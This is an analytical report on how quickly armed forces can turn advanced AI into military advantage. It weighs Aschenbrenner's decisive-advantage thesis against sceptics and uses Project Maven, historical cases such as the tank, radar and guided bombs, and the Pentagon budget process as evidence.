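# Integration bottlenecks and the military payoff of advanced AI

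## The steps between an AI model and a military advantage

Integration is the work of making a new technology function with the data, equipment, procedures and people an armed force already has. Artificial intelligence needs this work, as earlier technologies did. Somebody must buy the system, supply it with data, find computers to run it on, test it, and teach people to use and trust it. A bottleneck is a step whose slowness or limited capacity holds back the whole process. The severity of these bottlenecks matters to the balance of power because some forecasters expect the first state with very advanced AI to gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival with acceptable losses.

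### The claim and the reply

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for that expectation in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts across most intellectual work, would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers. It would produce a century of progress in weapons research in less than a decade, and robot factories would then build the resulting weapons in quantities no rival could match.

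Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead can matter. The US-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superhuman AI could matter as much, and that if AI starts to improve itself quickly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". He thinks such a lead would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could launch. He discusses obstacles in only one sentence, where he accepts that there may be "many frictions" but argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances.

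The Gulf War is a poor example of the military advantage that a lead of months in AI might bring. By 1991 the coalition's guided bombs, stealth aircraft and night sights had been in service for years, and crews had trained with them. Iraq lost to equipment that its opponents already knew how to use, which is quite different from a laboratory's lead in inventions.

The most serious sceptics accept that advanced AI could arrive but dispute its military benefits. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work) arrives, but doubts that it would bring easy victories. Opponents in war make themselves hard to predict, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes lose. Germany's attack on France in 1940 was a gamble that worked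 because Allied generals misread it for long enough. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail. Any weapon that gives one side an edge also becomes a prime target for the other, so the leading side must keep replacing its machines, and the rate of resupply limits its advantage.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) sorts the obstacles to adopting AI into eight groups, including technical problems, military culture, industry, testing and human oversight. As an example of slow organisational change, Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, notes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

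*Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a factory that makes 10 engines and 100 wheels a month. Each car needs one engine and four wheels, so the factory has enough wheels for 25 cars but only enough engines for 10. If an AI system triples wheel production to 300, the factory has enough wheels for 75 cars but still makes 10, because it has no more engines. Likewise, a state could greatly speed up invention and gain little military power if another step remained a bottleneck, and its opponent would be adapting in the meantime.

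AI might overcome these bottlenecks by speeding up the slow steps itself, or the leader in AI might skip most of them. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superhuman systems could be enough "even before being broadly deployed", through hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, small drone swarms aimed at its leaders, or engineered diseases. Hacking from a data centre does not require tank battalions to retrain. Weisiger answers that defences against human hackers, such as keeping critical systems off any network, would also make an AI's attacks less effective. That limits the shortcut but does not rule it out. The sceptical case is therefore strong where a whole force has to change, but much weaker where a small team could do the damage.

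### What armed forces use AI for now

Most military AI today sorts information. Steckler found that American systems are mainly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. Some software identifies vehicles and buildings in drone video and satellite images, and other software ranks possible targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article about the US defence department's AI chief, also lists readiness and budgeting as uses. The department's staff have GenAI.mil, a portal for office work that has offered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok since August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In Ukraine, when jamming cuts the radio link, guidance software keeps some small drones heading for a target the pilot has already chosen. Every system still has at least one pilot.

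Project Maven is a recurring example in this report. The Pentagon began it in 2017 solely to spot objects in drone video. It has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that commanders use to find and prioritise targets. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, says the platform combines detections from drone video, satellite imagery, troop records and supply data. The government owns the platform, a contractor runs it, and the contract allows spending of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029.

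Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Maven is based in the Pentagon's AI office, which was renamed the Super Intelligence Office this autumn under a presidential order on terminology. The new name does not mark a technical milestone (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

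For most of its life Maven relied on computer vision, an older and narrower technology than frontier models, the most capable general AI models available. Palantir then added Anthropic's Claude to its platform. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, computer vision had raised the number of targets that staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and Claude raised it to 5,000 by streamlining the operators' work. These are round numbers from an agency with a stake in the programme, so they indicate only the rough size of the gains.

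Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which wanted to rule out certain uses in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump gave the military six months to remove Claude (Michigan Public, 2026, *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the move was about 90% complete and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October Palantir's technology chief told an interviewer that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google along with open-weight ones, and that people building applications choose among them (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). So the military needed more than six months to replace one commercial model with others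 of the same general kind across its classified systems. Maven switched faster, presumably because the platform around the model was already in place.

### One tool, link by link

Seven steps lie between a working AI model and a military advantage: a requirement and funding, data, computing at the front, testing and authorisation, doctrine and trust, allies, and an effect on the opponent. For example, a company's tool that reads incoming images and reports and recommends targets would have to pass through all seven.

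An officer who wants the tool needs a requirement, which is an official statement of what the force lacks, and a budget that will pay for it year after year. Without both, the tool remains a trial. The Maven Smart System was widely used before it had secure funding. In March 2026, nearly nine years after Project Maven began, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered officials to make the system a "program of record", a programme with an established place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the deadline.

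Next, the tool has to be trained to recognize targets. CSIS estimates that this takes tens of thousands of labelled images for each type of object, and Maven at one time employed 400 people to label images. Much of their material showed deserts in Africa and the Middle East, so a war in different terrain would require more labelled images.

An AI model also needs computing power to run. A headquarters can use a data centre, but front-line units, vehicles and drones (the "tactical edge") often cannot, because they have little power and unreliable communications. Computing power is short even in the rear. In September, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres and called computing one of its biggest challenges (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

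Testers have to find out how often a targeting tool mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in bad weather and when the enemy uses decoys. Security officials have to review the tool and grant an authority to operate, which is formal permission to run software on a military network. The tool may need to work on several networks.

Once those steps are done, the writers of a force's doctrine (its official, taught account of how it fights) must decide who may act on a recommendation and how much checking comes first. Approval and checking can take up all the time the tool saves. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Finding the target ten minutes sooner matters much less when clearance takes an hour than when it takes five minutes. Officers who distrust the tool will also redo its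 work by hand.

In a coalition, the nearest aircraft may belong to an ally, whose crew can use an AI model's recommendation only if both governments have agreed to share the information behind it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined AI decision aids in coalitions and found that the main obstacles were political or bureaucratic.

The last step, striking the enemy, can also limit the advantage a model provides. If Maven's users really can process 5,000 targets a day, they can process far more than the average of about 340 a day that American forces struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. The two figures may not count quite the same thing. Taken at face value, they imply that strikes were limited by a shortage of aircraft, munitions, or targets worth hitting, rather than by how quickly targets could be recommended.

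Integration time runs from when a capability first exists to when it is in effective use across the force. It is the sum of all the steps if the force takes them one at a time, and the length of the longest step if it works on them all at once. Real programmes fall somewhere between. In every case, speeding up a step that is already short saves very little time.

### Three distinctions

Fielding means delivering a working system to the units that will use it. It comes before full integration, but outsiders easily confuse the two because the available numbers measure fielding. Maven was fielded quickly, growing from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Mazol. At the same conference Stanley, whose office runs Maven, said the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, from procurement onwards, to plan for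 a long war. Ukraine's F-16 fighters are a simpler example of the gap between fielding and integration. Washington agreed to the transfer in May 2023 and the first jets arrived in August 2024, but Ukrainian pilots needed several more months, and had crashes, before they could fly them consistently.

Some obstacles delay the military payoff of advanced AI, while others cap its size however long one waits. The need for secure data centres is a delay, because they take years to build but can be finished. Weisiger's unavoidable gamble is a cap. A delay can leave the eventual advantage intact, and it defeats Aschenbrenner's argument only if rivals use the time to catch up or find an answer. A low enough cap defeats the argument because no decisive advantage ever arrives. Some obstacles are hard to classify. A rule that a human must approve every strike caps the tempo of operations while it stands,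 but a frightened government could drop it quickly. Steckler expects a total war against an equal to lower most of the eight barriers, though component shortages and the difficulty of integration would remain.

AI can give a force an absolute advantage over its former self or a relative advantage over its opponent. It could make an army twice as effective and leave it no better placed against a neighbour that had done the same. Weisiger expects AI to widen the gap between modern forces and backward ones, but expects smaller gains against an advanced military, even one that does not use AGI. Aschenbrenner's claim is about relative advantage, so evidence that AI helped a strong force against a weak one supports it only in part. Slow integration does not by itself weaken the leader's relative position, because the rival may be slower.

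### Doubting the AI and doubting the army

People reject the idea of a decisive advantage for several reasons, which are often mixed together. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call Aschenbrenner's position the "dominance doctrine". One of the alternatives they describe is a loose family of views whose holders expect AI to take over much human work without giving any state a weapon that prevails over all others. These people also expect slower AI progress. But someone can expect rapid progress and still think armies will be slow to benefit from it, and this combination is the one worth testing.

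The argument that armed forces have little to fear or hope for from AI because it will stay mediocre now has very little support. Amadori and colleagues cited an estimate that AI systems of February 2025 could complete tasks of about 15 minutes on their own. By late 2026, the best models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Doubts about integration apply even to strong models, and they have persisted as models have improved. In September an American official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent, anonymously, that twenty minutes with Claude on a home computer did the work of four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on the government portal, connect other software to it, or use it inside an email inbox. This is one person's estimate about office work, but the portal already offered models from three of the leading companies,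 so a lack of good AI can hardly explain a twelvefold difference. A better model would help a home user on the day it was released, but it would not speed up work at the Pentagon until someone had connected it to government systems.

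## How long past technologies took to change warfare

Earlier inventions offer a starting estimate of how long an armed force will take to integrate a future AI system. Forecasters call this a base rate. They find how long similar cases typically took, then adjust for what is different about the new case. For a military technology, the interval runs from the year a force first had a working version to the year the technology made a large difference in war. This is a rough measure of integration time, partly because the difference can't be seen until there is a war.

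### The tank, the carrier and the guided bomb

Britain sent 49 tanks into action at Flers-Courcelette, on the Somme, in September 1916. They moved at walking pace and often broke down. Twenty-four years later, in 1940, German armoured divisions led the defeat of France in six weeks, although France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany. Engineers needed some of that time to improve engines, suspensions and radios, but these improvements were available to every major power. War on the Rocks points out that all the powers that fought the First World War developed tanks, aircraft and radios, but only Germany developed blitzkrieg, the method of combining them in fast, concentrated attacks.

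Developing doctrine took most of the time. In the 1920s and early 1930s, Heinz Guderian, a German infantry and communications officer, read British theorists of mechanised war and worked out how to run armoured operations. He met resistance from his own army, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*. Britain had invented the tank and published much of the theory, yet Germany made better use of both. A force can spend years on integration and still end up with a bad way of fighting. Kuo (2021) treats Britain's interwar armoured forces as a case of harmful innovation, in which a military changes and fights worse as a result, and follows them into the desert war in North Africa.

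The aircraft carrier has a similar history. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) recounts how the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 and wanted it mainly for aircraft that would spot for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and used it as a mobile airfield that could strike on its own, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor in December 1941. This contrast is slightly overstated, because British carrier aircraft had put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto a year earlier. But the British aircraft were slow biplanes, and the Royal Air Force had controlled Britain's naval aviation until 1939.

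Carriers also show that a delay can become a lasting limit. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. China had been working on it for two decades when Horowitz wrote, and was only starting to become competent.

For guided bombs, by contrast, the slow step was equipment. German guided bombs hit Allied ships in 1943, and American forces began using laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968. In a 1996 speech reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine, Sheila Widnall, then US Air Force secretary, said that guided weapons made up 0.2% of the bombs dropped in Vietnam, about 9% in the 1991 Gulf War and over 60% in NATO's 1995 bombing campaign in Bosnia.

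Sources disagree about the share of weapons that were guided in later wars. StrategyPage (2003) gives 7% for 1991, about 35% for Kosovo in 1999 and about 50% for Afghanistan. But The Christian Science Monitor's *'Smart bombs' move to center stage in US arsenal* puts the share at 98% for American aircraft attacking Serbian forces in 1999. The higher figure probably describes the opening weeks. Pentagon officials quoted that April in the Los Angeles Times' *Almost All U.S. Airstrikes Involve ‘Smart’ Bombs* said nearly all their strikes used guided weapons. Heavy bombers dropped many unguided bombs later in the campaign. The US Air Force's count for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was 68%.

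It took the United States about 35 years after the first laser-guided bombs to fight a large war in which a clear majority of the weapons it used were guided. In 1991 few of its aircraft could aim such bombs, and the Air Force spent the following years equipping more aircraft to do so. It also needed a cheaper weapon, and got one with a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a satellite-guided one. StrategyPage reports that production of these kits rose from 750 a month to 2,000 after the September 2001 attacks.

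Guided weapons, however, had a large effect twelve years before they made up most of the bombs used. In 1991 they were about a tenth of the munitions used but accounted for nearly 75% of the targets successfully hit, the Air Force historian Richard Hallion told The Christian Science Monitor. An AI system might likewise have a large effect while only a few units use it well.

### Why some forces adopt and others don't

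Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, explains such differences with his adoption-capacity theory. He argues that two requirements, one financial and one organisational, determine how fast a military innovation spreads and who gets it. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit of hardware and on whether civilian companies are already developing the underlying technology. The organisational requirement depends on how much the innovation disrupts what a force regards as its main task, and on whether it threatens the standing of an elite such as an air force's fighter pilots.

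High costs keep poorer states from adopting a new military technology. The leading power may also fail to adopt it if doing so requires deep reorganisation, because its existing way of fighting works and its senior officers have built careers on it. Horowitz regards this as one of the main ways new technology shifts the balance of power.

The theory also helps predict which uses of AI a force will adopt first. Horowitz judged in 2018 that Project Maven would be fairly easy to adopt, because software that sorts drone video doesn't threaten any high-status job. Maven's rapid growth since then fits his prediction. By contrast, the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. But Horowitz warns that arguments from military culture risk being circular, since it is hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried.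 The same problem affects any estimate of a force's capacity to reorganise.

Horowitz is less sure how quickly military AI will spread between states. Trained software is easy to copy, and commercial demand speeds the spread of technology, as it did with nineteenth-century railways. Both would shorten a first mover's lead. But the lead would last longer if most countries couldn't afford the computing needed for training, or if the most useful military systems came from secret military research.

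### Electricity and the slow general technologies

Horowitz thinks AI has more in common with electricity than with a weapon such as the submarine. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) test what that comparison implies. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving, has many uses, and produces its benefits only in combination with other inventions. They argue that such technologies change armed forces late and across many functions at once, and that much of the effect comes through civilian industry.

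Factory electrification shows why the benefits of a new technology can arrive late. A steam-powered factory had one central engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with an electric motor saved very little energy. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American manufacturing in 1899. Their share reached 55% in 1919, and productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

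Armed forces were about as slow. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the Royal Navy had wireless sets by 1900, but its network was still patchy in 1914. Aircraft radios barely worked in the First World War, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with them until 1938. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it. Captains had been masters of their own ships and saw that radio would let officials on land give them orders. Ding and Dafoe cite a political scientist's judgement that it took a world war, several acts of Congress and presidential orders to force the change.

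People also failed to foresee how electricity would change war. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected electric rays that would kill whole armies, but the real effects came from searchlights, telephones, centrally aimed naval guns and the interception of radio messages. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who did more than almost anyone to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

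Whether a military benefited from electrical technology depended on its country's civilian industry. The Russian military trained scientists, bought equipment and pioneered radio jamming in 1904, but Russia had no leading electrical company and imported key components, which Russian factories could not replace once war cut off supplies. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and captured 100,000 men.

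Ding and Dafoe check this explanation against the submarine, which had a narrow purpose. The first modern submarine entered American service in 1900, and every leading navy had a substantial fleet by 1913. Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment, although its poverty and military culture were the same in both cases. The comparison supports their view that electricity's breadth made it hard to absorb, though the check covers only one technology in two countries.

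Ding and Dafoe conclude that the forces best placed to use AI are those that can draw on a large pool of ordinary AI engineers rather than a few star researchers. If AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep-learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects could take until around the 2050s. They acknowledge that some evidence suggests the wait gets shorter with each successive general-purpose technology.

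The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology*. The paper separates four stages: new methods, products built on those methods, early adoption by individuals, and adaptation by organisations and the law. Each stage has its own speed limit, so new methods can arrive quickly while organisations and the law adapt slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and they write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

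That makes adoption data the right test. In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. They sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion", a distinction close to the one between fielding and integration. They also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

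Kapoor and Narayanan make one exception that matters a great deal in war. In a 2026 essay for their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they note that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A military hacking unit with a few dozen members is more like that attacker than like an army.

### The bomb, radar and the proximity fuze

Some military technologies changed warfare within a few years. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, the US Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, and American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Most of the project's money went into the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium. Almost nobody in the armed forces had to change how they worked, because one specially trained air group with modified B-29 bombers could deliver the bombs.

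In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI will differ from the bomb. A nuclear explosion proves that its builders have succeeded and has an immediate effect, they observe, whereas no clear threshold marks the arrival of AGI, and its effects would depend on years of adoption. In *The Path of Most Resistance* (2025), Dumbacher also expects AGI to follow the path of earlier innovations that do not themselves cause physical destruction. The bomb's history also suggests that fast integration does not guarantee a decisive advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin during that time.

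British radar began when the Air Ministry heard a rumour that Germany had a death ray and asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into it. He thought a death ray unlikely and proposed using radio to detect aircraft instead. He demonstrated the principle in February 1935, and by the summer of 1940 Britain was using a chain of coastal radar stations to guide its fighters to German bombers.

The radar stations would have achieved little without an organisation to act on their reports. Fighter Command, created in 1936, built a network of telephone lines, filter rooms and plotting tables that turned radar echoes into orders for pilots. The air force began practising interceptions with simulated radar reports that same year, well before the chain of stations was complete.

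The Americans at Pearl Harbor had radar but no working organisation to act on its warnings. Operators on Oahu detected the Japanese aircraft on the morning of the attack and telephoned a warning. The information centre was almost empty, and the officer on duty took the echo for a flight of American bombers and told the operators not to worry.

The proximity fuze came into use even faster. It is a tiny radio in the nose of a shell that detonates the shell when it passes close to an aircraft, so gunners don't need a direct hit or a correctly set timer. American physicists began work on it in the summer of 1940. Their main problem was making radio valves that could survive being fired from a gun. In January 1943 the cruiser USS Helena used the fuze to shoot down a Japanese aircraft. Gun crews loaded the new shells much as they had the old ones. The Allies kept the fuze out of land battles in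 Europe until December 1944 because they feared Germany would recover a dud and copy it.

All three programmes had a narrow purpose, the urgency of a current or expected war, and a new organisation with its own money. In the United States, this was a wartime research office run by civilian scientists. It spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and radar countermeasures, more than on any other category. The new devices also went into existing ships, aircraft and guns. Radar required the most reorganisation from its users and took the longest.

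Urgency alone was not enough to make a technology change warfare quickly. Britain and France desperately needed the tank from 1916 to 1918 but still hadn't worked out how best to use it by the armistice. A few uses of AI, such as the software that guides a drone over its last few hundred metres in Ukraine, have the features of the fast cases, but rebuilding a whole force around AI does not.

### How far to trust the analogy

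The time a technology took to change warfare can vary tenfold depending on the start date. Ding and Dafoe list radar among the slow results of electricity because they count from Hertz's experiments in 1888, but radar took five years if counted from Watson-Watt's demonstration. For carrier aviation, the attack on Pearl Harbor came 23 years after the first true carrier and 31 years after the American pilot Eugene Ely took off from the cruiser USS Birmingham in November 1910.

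The time AI takes to change warfare could be measured from the rise of deep learning in the early 2010s, the start of Project Maven in 2017, or the future arrival of AGI. Aschenbrenner's claim concerns the last of these. By then, however, a military would have earlier work to build on. Maven's change of models in 2026 suggests that a more powerful model could use the connections already built for its predecessor.

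The choice of end date also affects these figures. Europe's great powers did not fight one another between 1918 and 1939, so part of the tank's 24 years was a wait for the next major war. Ending the count in 1935, when Germany formed its first armoured divisions, would cut the figure to 19.

Historians also choose to write about inventions that worked, and seldom about projects such as the nuclear-powered bomber, on which the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 without ever flying one. They neglect technologies with broad uses, too. Ding and Dafoe mention a review of 60 military innovations, drawn from 73 books and articles, that leaves out electricity. Both omissions make integration look faster and more certain than it usually is.

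Because AI arrives as software, the wait should be shorter, but how much shorter will vary widely. Horowitz notes that a remotely piloted Reaper drone and one that flew itself would look identical from outside, since only the software would differ. Delivering AI as software could remove much of the delay where the slow step is making and fitting equipment, as it was with guided bombs. It would have done little for the tank or the carrier, because officers had to work out a new way to fight. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that instant delivery has probably made AI spread only slightly faster, because delivery is one of many steps.

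The intervals in the table are approximate. Those for the fuze, the bomb and radar start when development began, while the others start from a working version, so the real gap between the fast and slow cases is wider than the table shows.

| Technology | Start | Large effect | Years | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity fuze | 1940 | 1943 | 3 | Making the electronics tough enough |
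| Atomic bomb | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Producing uranium and plutonium |
| Radar (Britain) | 1935 | 1940 | 5 | Building stations and a reporting network |
| Submarine | 1900 | 1914 | 14 | Building fleets and training crews |
| Radio (US Navy) | 1899 | about 1914 | 15 | Captains' resistance |
| Aircraft carrier | 1918 | 1941 | 23 | Doctrine |
| Laser-guided bomb | 1968 | 1991 | 23 | Equipping aircraft |
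| Tank | 1916 | 1940 | 24 | Doctrine, radios and engines |
| Electricity in all its military uses | 1870s | 1914 to 1940s | 40 to 70 | Skills, industry and related inventions |

These cases support a starting estimate of three to five years for a narrow AI tool that a threatened state builds for existing equipment, and roughly 15 to 25 years for AI that a peacetime force has to reorganise itself around. The full effect may take even longer, as it did with electricity. The lower end of the 15-to-25-year range is the better first guess, because AI needs less new hardware than most of these technologies did and armed forces have been working on it since at least 2017. This assumes that AI doesn't do the reorganising itself.

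## Getting a requirement, a budget and a contract

To keep an AI tool permanently, an American military unit needs an official requirement, money from Congress and a contract with a supplier. The Pentagon plans its spending through a cycle that Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary in the early 1960s. The cycle runs on a fixed calendar, however fast the technology changes.

### From a need to a contract

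The unit starts by writing down what it can't do now and why that matters. Its service, such as the Army or the Navy, compares this need with many others. If the service approves the need, it adds the tool to its five-year spending plan. The defence secretary's staff review these plans in the autumn and cut them to fit the total budget. The president then sends a budget request to Congress, usually in February. Congress passes an authorisation act, which sets policy and approves programmes, and an appropriations act, which provides the money. Once the fiscal year begins on 1 October, a contracting officer can commit the new money to a supplier, often after a competition.

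Suppose that in December 2026 an intelligence officer in the Pacific proposes a tool that matches ship sightings from different sensors. Fiscal 2027 has already begun, and the services finished their plans for fiscal 2028 in the summer, so the fiscal 2029 budget is the first one still open.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The officer writes up the need |
| Summer 2027 | The service puts the tool in its plan for fiscal 2029 to 2033 |
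| Autumn 2027 | The defence secretary's staff review the plan |
| February 2028 | The president's request goes to Congress |
| 1 October 2028 | Money becomes available if Congress has passed the appropriation |
| Spring 2029 | Money becomes available if Congress is about six months late |
| June 2029 | The officer gets a contract, if bidding waited for the money |

The first spending is therefore 22 months away if Congress acts on time, and about 30 months if it is late. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that frontier models update every few months. If a new generation came out every six months, there would be three by October 2028 and five by June 2029. If one came out every three months, there would be seven and ten. The damage depends on how the officer words the requirement. A contract for access to the best available model would still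 be useful, but one for a specific named model would be out of date before anyone signed it.

Few officers would simply wait when they could pay for a trial out of operating money or use a contract that another office already holds. The Pentagon has also had a programme since 2022 for buying promising equipment quickly. SpektreWorks, a very small company, won a $30 million contract through it in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. Steckler reports that LUCAS was flying in combat less than a year later.

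Software can move quickly too. *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (Plumb and Horowitz, 2025) describes a programme to combine data for military command centres. It produced a basic working version in 18 months and was in use around the world six months later. Radha Plumb used to run the office that led this work, so she has a reason to think well of it. She and Horowitz nevertheless describe the Pentagon as stuck with impressive AI trials that don't spread.

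The budget cycle therefore delays the point at which a whole force can rely on a tool, train with it and plan around it, but it seldom prevents a trial.

### Why software fits the budget badly

Congress divides defence money into many budget lines, each for a stated purpose and a limited time. Research money generally lasts two years, procurement money three and operating money one. These categories suit a truck, which engineers design, factories build and mechanics maintain, but a software team may do all three kinds of work in the same week. A manager with only operating money left can easily pay for repairs, but a major new function may count as development and need research money. Moving large sums between lines requires the agreement of congressional committees.

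The Pentagon has a special appropriation that covers software from development to maintenance, but Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, calls it a limited pilot. Commands still buy most of their software tools with operating money, which also pays for training, repairs and flying hours. The war with Iran has drained those accounts. In May the Pentagon put the war's cost at $29 billion and admitted that the figure was incomplete. The Navy cut exercises and flying. In June the White House asked Congress for another $87.6 billion, with no line for AI software. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells planning software to military commands and would gain from such a line. But the competition for operating money is real, and it means that a war increases demand for AI tools while using up the money that pays for them.

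If Congress hasn't passed an appropriation by 1 October, it normally passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that keeps spending close to the previous year's level. These laws generally forbid "new starts", programmes that had no money the previous year, because they have no level to continue and Congress hasn't yet decided whether it wants them. Between fiscal 2010 and fiscal 2026, Congress passed the defence appropriation on time only once, for fiscal 2019. An official planning a new AI programme should therefore expect to lose several months.

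Even established projects can be delayed. In October 2022 the Pentagon was dividing Project Maven between offices while the government ran on a continuing resolution, and an official blamed Congress for holding up the move (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

Outsiders can follow much of this in public budget documents. A tool has passed this step if it has its own budget line and money planned for several years ahead. A press release about a contract worth "up to" a large sum is much weaker evidence, because the figure is a ceiling and the Pentagon may spend far less.

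### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, launched the Replicator Initiative to show that the Pentagon could move faster. It aimed to deliver cheap autonomous systems "at a scale of multiple thousands" within 18 to 24 months. Steckler reports that it had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each, whereas most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost less than $1,000.

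Getting new money through the ordinary budget cycle would have taken about as long as Replicator's whole schedule, so Hicks gave the programme no budget line of its own and paid for it from money the services already had. She presented this as a way to avoid new bureaucracy. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that this funding choice caused many of the later problems. Because the services supplied the money, they insisted on using their existing contract arrangements. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and some of the officers who made the decisions may have lacked the necessary technical knowledge. One acquisition office then managed the Switchblade's airframe while another managed its munition.

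Steckler blames not only procedure but also the weakness of American drone manufacturing, which no budget reform could have fixed in two years. Hundreds of drones in 24 months is also quick by Pentagon standards. But Replicator still fell far short of its goal by the deadline, despite the personal backing of the department's second most senior official, so high-level attention is not enough.

### Reforms since 2024

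In its final report in March 2024, a commission that Congress had set up to study the budget process proposed replacing McNamara's system, merging many small budget lines, letting managers use any of the main types of money for software, and allowing some new starts under a continuing resolution. These changes would directly address the delays in the Pacific officer's case. Several would be the hardest to get because they require Congress to give up some control.

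The Pentagon has gone further with the rules it controls. In 2025 it abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), through which the services had to get major requirements approved. It has also replaced its programme executive offices with portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a family of related systems, so a single executive could have managed both halves of the Switchblade.

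Steckler points out drawbacks to these reforms. JCIDS was slow, but companies and buyers could use it to find out what the military needed, and without some minimum standard they may have to guess. The new executives take on contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity work that several teams used to share, after the department lost about 8% of its civilian staff in 2025. Central control also doesn't guarantee good results. One joint office has run the F-35 fighter programme since 2001, yet it has had more than ten years of delays and $250 billion in cost growth.

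The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 put parts of two reform bills into law, the House's SPEED Act and the Senate's FoRGED Act. It also authorised a protected environment for testing AI, a team to evaluate AI models across the department and a committee to assign responsibility for them. Kane and Chaudhry found that by August 2026 the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a Naval Postgraduate School guide for programme managers, Courtney sets the act's binding requirements beside the defence secretary's demand for wartime speed, both of which managers have to satisfy.

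Past attempts at reform are a reason for caution. Steckler quotes an Army history of defence acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009, which concluded that study after study had made similar recommendations and led to "only minor improvements". The current changes are larger than most, but abolishing JCIDS shortens only the first step in the table, and most of the remaining dates depend on the annual budget.

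### The January 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy in the form of a memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. It orders the military to become an "AI-first" force and names seven priority projects, which it calls Pace-Setting Projects:

- Swarm Forge brings elite combat units and technology companies together to try new ways of fighting.
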